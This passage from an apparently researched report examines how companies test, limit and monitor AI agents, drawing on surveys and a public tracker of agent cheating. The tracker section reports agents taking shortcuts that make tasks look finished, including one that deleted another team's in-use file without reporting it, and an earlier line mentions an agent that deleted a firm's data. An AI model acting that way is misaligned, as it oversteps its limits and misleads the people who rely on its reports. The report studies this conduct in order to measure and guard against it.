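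Zweifel-Keegan expects that companies will need detailed logs of who authorised each task and what limits applied if they are to survive an investigation. The law does not yet require such logs. Zweifel-Keegan also notes in the column that hacking laws are harder to apply to agents because they require a person to have intended the access. A company could therefore avoid liability under those laws if its agent broke into another firm's system by mistake, although the other firm might still sue for its losses.

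Public companies can also mislead investors about their own use of AI. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the head of enforcement at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, has said its lawyers are looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly. If that scrutiny discourages companies from presenting pilots as finished deployments, their competitors will have fewer inflated announcements to copy.

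## How well are agents tested in practice?

Most companies with agents do some testing before launch, but few check an agent against a prepared set of cases with known answers. Companies rely mostly on people to review the agent's work, often after launch. Nobody seems to have studied whether companies test less when a vendor drove the purchase, so the evidence on that question is indirect.

### Teams with agents in use

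The most detailed account is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Berkeley, the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo and several other institutions. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main survey results cover only the 86 respondents whose agents were in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so most of the percentages are based on even fewer answers.

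Of the 60 people who answered the question about autonomy, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said it took fewer than five. Only 31 people said how they evaluated their agent. Of these, 23 (74%) had experts, operators or users check whether its output was correct, though chance alone could move that percentage by about 15 points in either direction. Pan and colleagues conclude that these agents depend "primarily" on human evaluation. But respondents could choose several methods, and 52% had a language model grade the output, while 42% used fixed rules.

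In the interviews, 15 of the 20 teams had no benchmark of their own. They compared versions of the agent on live users, collected feedback and monitored the agent in production. The other five built their own sets of test tasks, and four of those teams used material they already had, such as logs and support tickets. Building a test set is harder in regulated industries, where some teams spent months collecting and labelling data. One team's agent prepares requests for insurers to approve medical treatment, and its mistakes may not be noticed until a payment fails or a patient has to wait.

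Only 39% of survey respondents had compared their agent with the software or people that would otherwise do the job, and 26% said no meaningful comparison existed. So most of these teams could not fully demonstrate a need for their agents, even though the agents were in use. Of those who made the comparison, 83% preferred the agent. That figure likely overstates how often agents win, because a team whose agent lost would probably not have deployed it and so would not be in the sample.

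The sample also leaves out the buyers who matter most for vendor push. Pan and colleagues looked for teams behind successful systems and found many through Berkeley's events and their own contacts. Of the 20 teams they interviewed, 17 had written their own agent software. An accountancy practice that received an agent in its office software bundle would not have appeared in this study, and it probably tests its agent less than the teams in the study do.

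### Why limits can stand in for tests

Developers in the study most often named technical performance, including reliability, as their top challenge, yet their agents had reached production. Pan and colleagues explain this by the limits teams set. One agent diagnoses faults and writes bug reports for engineers but can't change the live system. Others have to pass automatic checks in an isolated copy of the system, or have only the permissions of the employee using them. In 16 of the 20 cases, people had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. Many teams also gave the agent to their own staff before giving customers access.

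Limiting what an agent can do can provide more certainty than testing it, and take less work. Suppose a shop wants to be 95% sure that its agent wrongly deletes an order less than once in 1,000 tasks. It would have to run about 3,000 test tasks without a wrong deletion, because an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks still has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure. If the agent's login can't delete orders, the shop only has to check the login's permissions.

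Requiring approval also tests the agent during ordinary work. If employees approve or reject 200 proposed refunds a day, the shop will have 4,000 judged cases after 20 working days, all from its own customers. But this works only if somebody keeps the results and the employees read the proposals. An agent that is right 99% of the time makes about two mistakes a day, and people who rarely find mistakes tend to stop looking carefully. If they miss half of them, about one wrong refund goes out each day, and the shop's records show only half the agent's true error rate.

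The number of steps is also a crude measure of danger, since the agent that deleted PocketOS's data needed only one command. An agent that can't change anything can still reveal secrets, and 69% of the agents in the survey retrieved confidential data. The interviewed teams said they put correctness ahead of security and relied partly on the same limits to keep their agents secure. The limits don't show that an agent is worth having either, because a harmless agent can still waste people's time.

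Managers report similar caution. Fortune (2025) reported that in a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, 43% trusted agents with only limited or routine tasks and 39% kept them to supervised or less important work. Amazon's cloud business and the automation company Workato sponsored the survey, and neither gains much from exaggerating customers' distrust. The survey and Pan and colleagues' study predate much better models, so companies have probably loosened some of their limits since. Those that did so without recording how the agent performed under supervision gave up a safeguard without evidence that they no longer needed it.

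### Testing by companies that make AI products

Even companies that specialize in AI may not test thoroughly. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 companies that make AI products and found that 63% had low confidence in whether model updates improved their products. It also found that 25.9% had no explicit criteria for evaluating them and 70.4% left testing to developers as a side task.

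These percentages correspond to 17, 7 and 19 companies, so one company's answer can change a figure by almost four points. The paper reporting the survey also proposes a new benchmark, so the researchers had a reason to look for poor testing. But the companies had little reason to make themselves look worse than they were.

Developers know where their product is fragile, so leaving tests to them isn't always a mistake. The risk is that they test the cases they had in mind when they built it, and leave testing until last. The lack of confidence about updates is more worrying for customers, because a vendor may replace the model in its product several times a year. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running because a newer one would have broken the agent.

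*AlphaEval* shows why a seller's test is a weak substitute for the buyer's own. It tested six models inside four commercial products, using 94 tasks from seven companies that use agents in their main business. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64 out of 100 in Anthropic's Claude Code but 53 in OpenAI's Codex. Average scores ranged from 62 in technology research to 30 in human resources. Newer models would presumably do better, but buyers would still need to test the whole product on their own kind of work.

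Princeton University researchers likewise found that reliability depends heavily on the type of task. An agent that is reliable at open-ended reasoning may struggle with structured customer service. The newest models they tested broke rules much less often than earlier ones, but the most common violations were still incorrect charges and refunds. Agents also looked safer and more predictable once the researchers had removed errors in the benchmark's grading. A company that writes a test in a hurry can grade a good agent wrongly and reject it.

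### Letting agents release changes without approval

The technology news site VentureBeat surveyed companies in June, July and August 2026 about how they test agents. One question was whether they would let an agent put a code or system change into production based only on automated tests, with no person approving it. The table combines companies that already allowed this for some low-risk changes with those preparing to do so within a year.

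| | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 157 | 108 | 140 |
| Allow it or plan to, among all respondents | 66% | Not given | 47% |
| Allow it or plan to, among those with autonomous agents | Not given | 75% | 56% |

The fall from 75% to 56% in a month is large. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) also reported that the share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%. In random samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 13 points.

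But the two surveys covered different companies, and neither was a random sample. Respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who had chosen to take part. Plumb checked one difference between the groups, which was that people with the final say over AI purchases rose from 44% of respondents in July to 53% in August. That can't explain the fall, because these buyers were keener than average to remove human approval in both months, so having more of them should have raised the August figure. Even among these buyers, the share dropped from 88% to 61%.

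The groups also seem to have differed in other ways. The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies rarely adopt software that fast, so August's respondents were probably a different sort of company. The June figure is weak evidence of a real change, because it can be compared with August's among all respondents and that comparison also shows a fall. But August is still the only low result. The surveys show that many companies were willing to remove the human check, but not that companies in general have become more cautious.

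They were willing to do so even though they distrusted the tests. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports that in June only 5% fully trusted automated evaluation, and the most common complaint, from 29%, was that test results matched real outcomes poorly. Half had released an agent or AI feature in the past year that passed their tests and then caused a problem for customers. In July the figure was 49%, according to *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Renascence that gives the sample size as 108.

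The figure rose to 61% by August, but that covered only organisations that test before deployment. Excluding the 8% in June that ran no such tests raises the June figure to 54%, so the increase is smaller than it looks. A failure also doesn't prove that the tests were bad, because a company that releases more features is more likely to have at least one failure.

That may also explain an odd finding in the July survey. Renascence reported that companies whose agents had passed tests and then failed were moving faster than others towards removing human approval. A company that releases many agents will have more failures and also more approvals to automate, even if the failures don't change its attitude to human approval. These companies may also be learning nothing from their mistakes.

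### Checks after launch

Many companies would struggle to tell whether an agent had gone wrong. In June, VentureBeat found that 51% of organisations monitored only whether their agent was functioning, using measures such as speed, cost and error messages. Only 23% automatically checked whether its answers were right. The larger group's monitoring would not detect a refund agent that quickly paid £40 to the wrong person without producing an error message. In a survey reported in *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026), 62% of IT professionals used agents to diagnose outages, but 56% could not measure the quality of the agents' output.

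Companies that check their agents more carefully may appear to have more trouble with them. Sinch, which sells a communications platform, surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries. According to the University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*, 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent after launch. The share was 81% among those with the most mature governance. Good governance presumably doesn't cause agents to fail, but these companies may run more agents or notice leaks of customer data that others miss. Such leaks were the most common reason for a rollback.

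Galileo surveyed more than 500 practitioners for *The State of AI Evaluations in 2026*. Teams that spent at least 40% of their development time on evaluation reported reliability scores 26.7 points higher than other teams. Galileo sells evaluation tools, so it has a commercial interest in this result, and teams that can spend so much time on testing probably have other advantages, such as more staff. Galileo does acknowledge that better testing can raise the number of reported incidents because it detects more of them, and gives the hypothetical example of a telecoms company whose reported incidents triple in the first month after it starts testing properly.

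### What vendors disclose

Only four of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index had a published safety evaluation specific to the agent, so outsiders can seldom make up for weak testing by reading the vendor's results. Published tests of the underlying model cover only part of the risk, because whether a model refuses to help with a weapon, for example, has little to do with whether an agent built on it will pay the right invoice.

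Most public safety data on models also come from their developers, according to the Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026). The AI security start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker on 1 December 2026 to provide independent results. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat, meaning they take a shortcut that makes a task look finished or breaks a limit they should have respected.

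Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces and repeats every variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

Cheating rates varied widely among the 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Rates also differed greatly between models from the same company. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives 8.0% for Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

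Gray Swan designed the scenarios to give agents an opportunity to cheat, so these rates don't mean that an agent built on Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat on most of its daily work. Gray Swan also keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train their models on them. This makes the scores harder to inflate, but outsiders can't judge whether the scenarios resemble their own work. The comparison between models is more useful than any single rate.

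### Buyers who accept a bundled model

A company that buys an agent in a bundle usually doesn't choose the model inside it and may not know which one it is. Knowing the vendor is no substitute for knowing the model, as Google's three results show. When an agent comes at no extra charge, the vendor pays the running costs, so it has a reason to use a cheap model. A cheap model may behave well, but the buyer has no way to tell whether it does.

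Suppose the accountancy practice's agent carries out 3,000 small tasks a month, and 1% of them offer a chance to cheat, for instance by marking a client's email as answered without answering it. If Gray Swan's rates applied to those 30 tasks, the agent would cheat about once every four months with the best model and about 19 times a month with the worst. The vendor could replace one model with the other in a routine update without changing the product's name or price.

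Updates can also help customers. A vendor that moves everyone to a more honest model protects thousands of firms that would never have switched on their own. In practice, buyers differ in whether they can check an update. The furniture retailer from the earlier example can rerun its 500 old refund requests after each one, provided that the vendor announces it. The accountancy practice never had a test to repeat, so its best protection is probably a limit on the agent, such as letting it draft emails but not send them.

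### Does testing depend on who wanted the agent?

No published study appears to compare testing in deployments led by vendors, managers and employees. Existing surveys didn't ask who proposed each agent, and they would be too small for this comparison even if they had. Pan and colleagues' survey, for example, got 31 answers about evaluation methods, which would be only about ten for each of the three groups.

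Vendor-led deployments appear to get less testing. When an agent is turned on by default, as at the accountancy practice, buyers have no obvious point at which to test it. Buyers also depend on vendors for the tests themselves. In VentureBeat's June survey, 30% of organisations mainly used evaluation tools from OpenAI or Anthropic, and another 17% had no dedicated tool. A company can run a good test with a vendor's software if it supplies its own test cases. If it also uses the vendor's cases, it only repeats the vendor's testing, which *AlphaEval* suggests is often poor.

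Other evidence supports the opposite view. When a vendor sends engineers, as OpenAI did at BBVA, the customer gets people who know how to measure an agent's accuracy. Most of the well-known failures described earlier began with a company's own executives or developers, not a salesperson.

VentureBeat's figures are also weak evidence that managers are more willing than their staff to skip checks. In July, 88% of people with the final say over purchases worked at companies that allowed unreviewed changes or planned to, compared with about 65% of everyone else, according to a rough calculation from the published shares. In August the gap was smaller, with 61% against about 50%. Only about 50 of July's respondents had the final say, and they may have known more about their company's plans. If their answers reflect their own preferences, though, management-led adoption could involve less checking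 than vendor-led adoption.

Employee-led adoption probably includes both the most and the least tested uses of AI. A developer who installs a coding agent can run the program's existing tests on every change. An employee who pastes a customer's letter into an unapproved chatbot may read the answer carefully, but the company hasn't tested the chatbot and doesn't know it is being used.

"Vendor-led" is therefore too broad a category. It covers both vendors that turn an agent on by default and vendors that send engineers to work with the customer, and these two approaches probably lead to different amounts of testing.

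### A study that could settle it

A useful study would compare four groups of deployments: agents that arrived in a bundle or by default, agents that a vendor's staff sold and installed, agents that managers ordered, and agents that employees asked for. It would need about 170 deployments per group, or 680 in all, to detect a difference between testing rates of 50% and 35%. Researchers would classify each deployment from dated emails and contracts before seeing any testing information, so that poor testing didn't bias them toward classifying an agent as vendor-driven.

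They would also have to compare agents that do equally risky work. Suppose companies test 20% of low-risk agents and 80% of high-risk ones, regardless of who proposed them. If three-quarters of bundled agents are low-risk but only a quarter of those requested by employees are, companies will test 35% of the bundled agents and 65% of the requested ones. Bundling would seem to reduce testing even though it had no effect. Comparing companies that obtained the same product in different ways would remove much of this problem.

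Microsoft's postponed billing default could provide such a comparison. If it takes effect in early 2027, small firms that buy Copilot Business just before the change will have to switch on paid agents themselves, while similar firms that buy just afterwards will have them on by default. Suppose 20 of every 100 earlier buyers use the agents and 12 of those 20 test them first, while 60 of every 100 later buyers use them and 15 of those 60 test them first. For every 100 buyers, the default would have added 40 firms that use agents but only three that tested them first. Some firms might hurry to buy before the change, so researchers should leave out purchases made in the weeks around it. They should include later buyers whose reseller turned the default off, because excluding them would make the two groups less alike.

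An experiment could isolate the effect of sales deadlines. A vendor or reseller would offer all its potential customers the same discount but randomly choose half of them to sign by the end of the quarter. The other half would have until they finished testing to accept. Vendors may not want to publish an unfavourable result, so a large public buyer that negotiates prices for many agencies might be a better partner.

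Nearly all companies say they have tested their agents, so in any of these designs researchers should ask for the record of the test. They should check how many cases came from the company's own work, who chose them, whether anyone examined the agent's permissions, and what result would have stopped the launch. They should then take a random sample of perhaps 200 completed tasks from each agent and judge the work themselves. If they relied on failures reported by companies, those that monitor their agents best would look worse than those that never notice a mistake.
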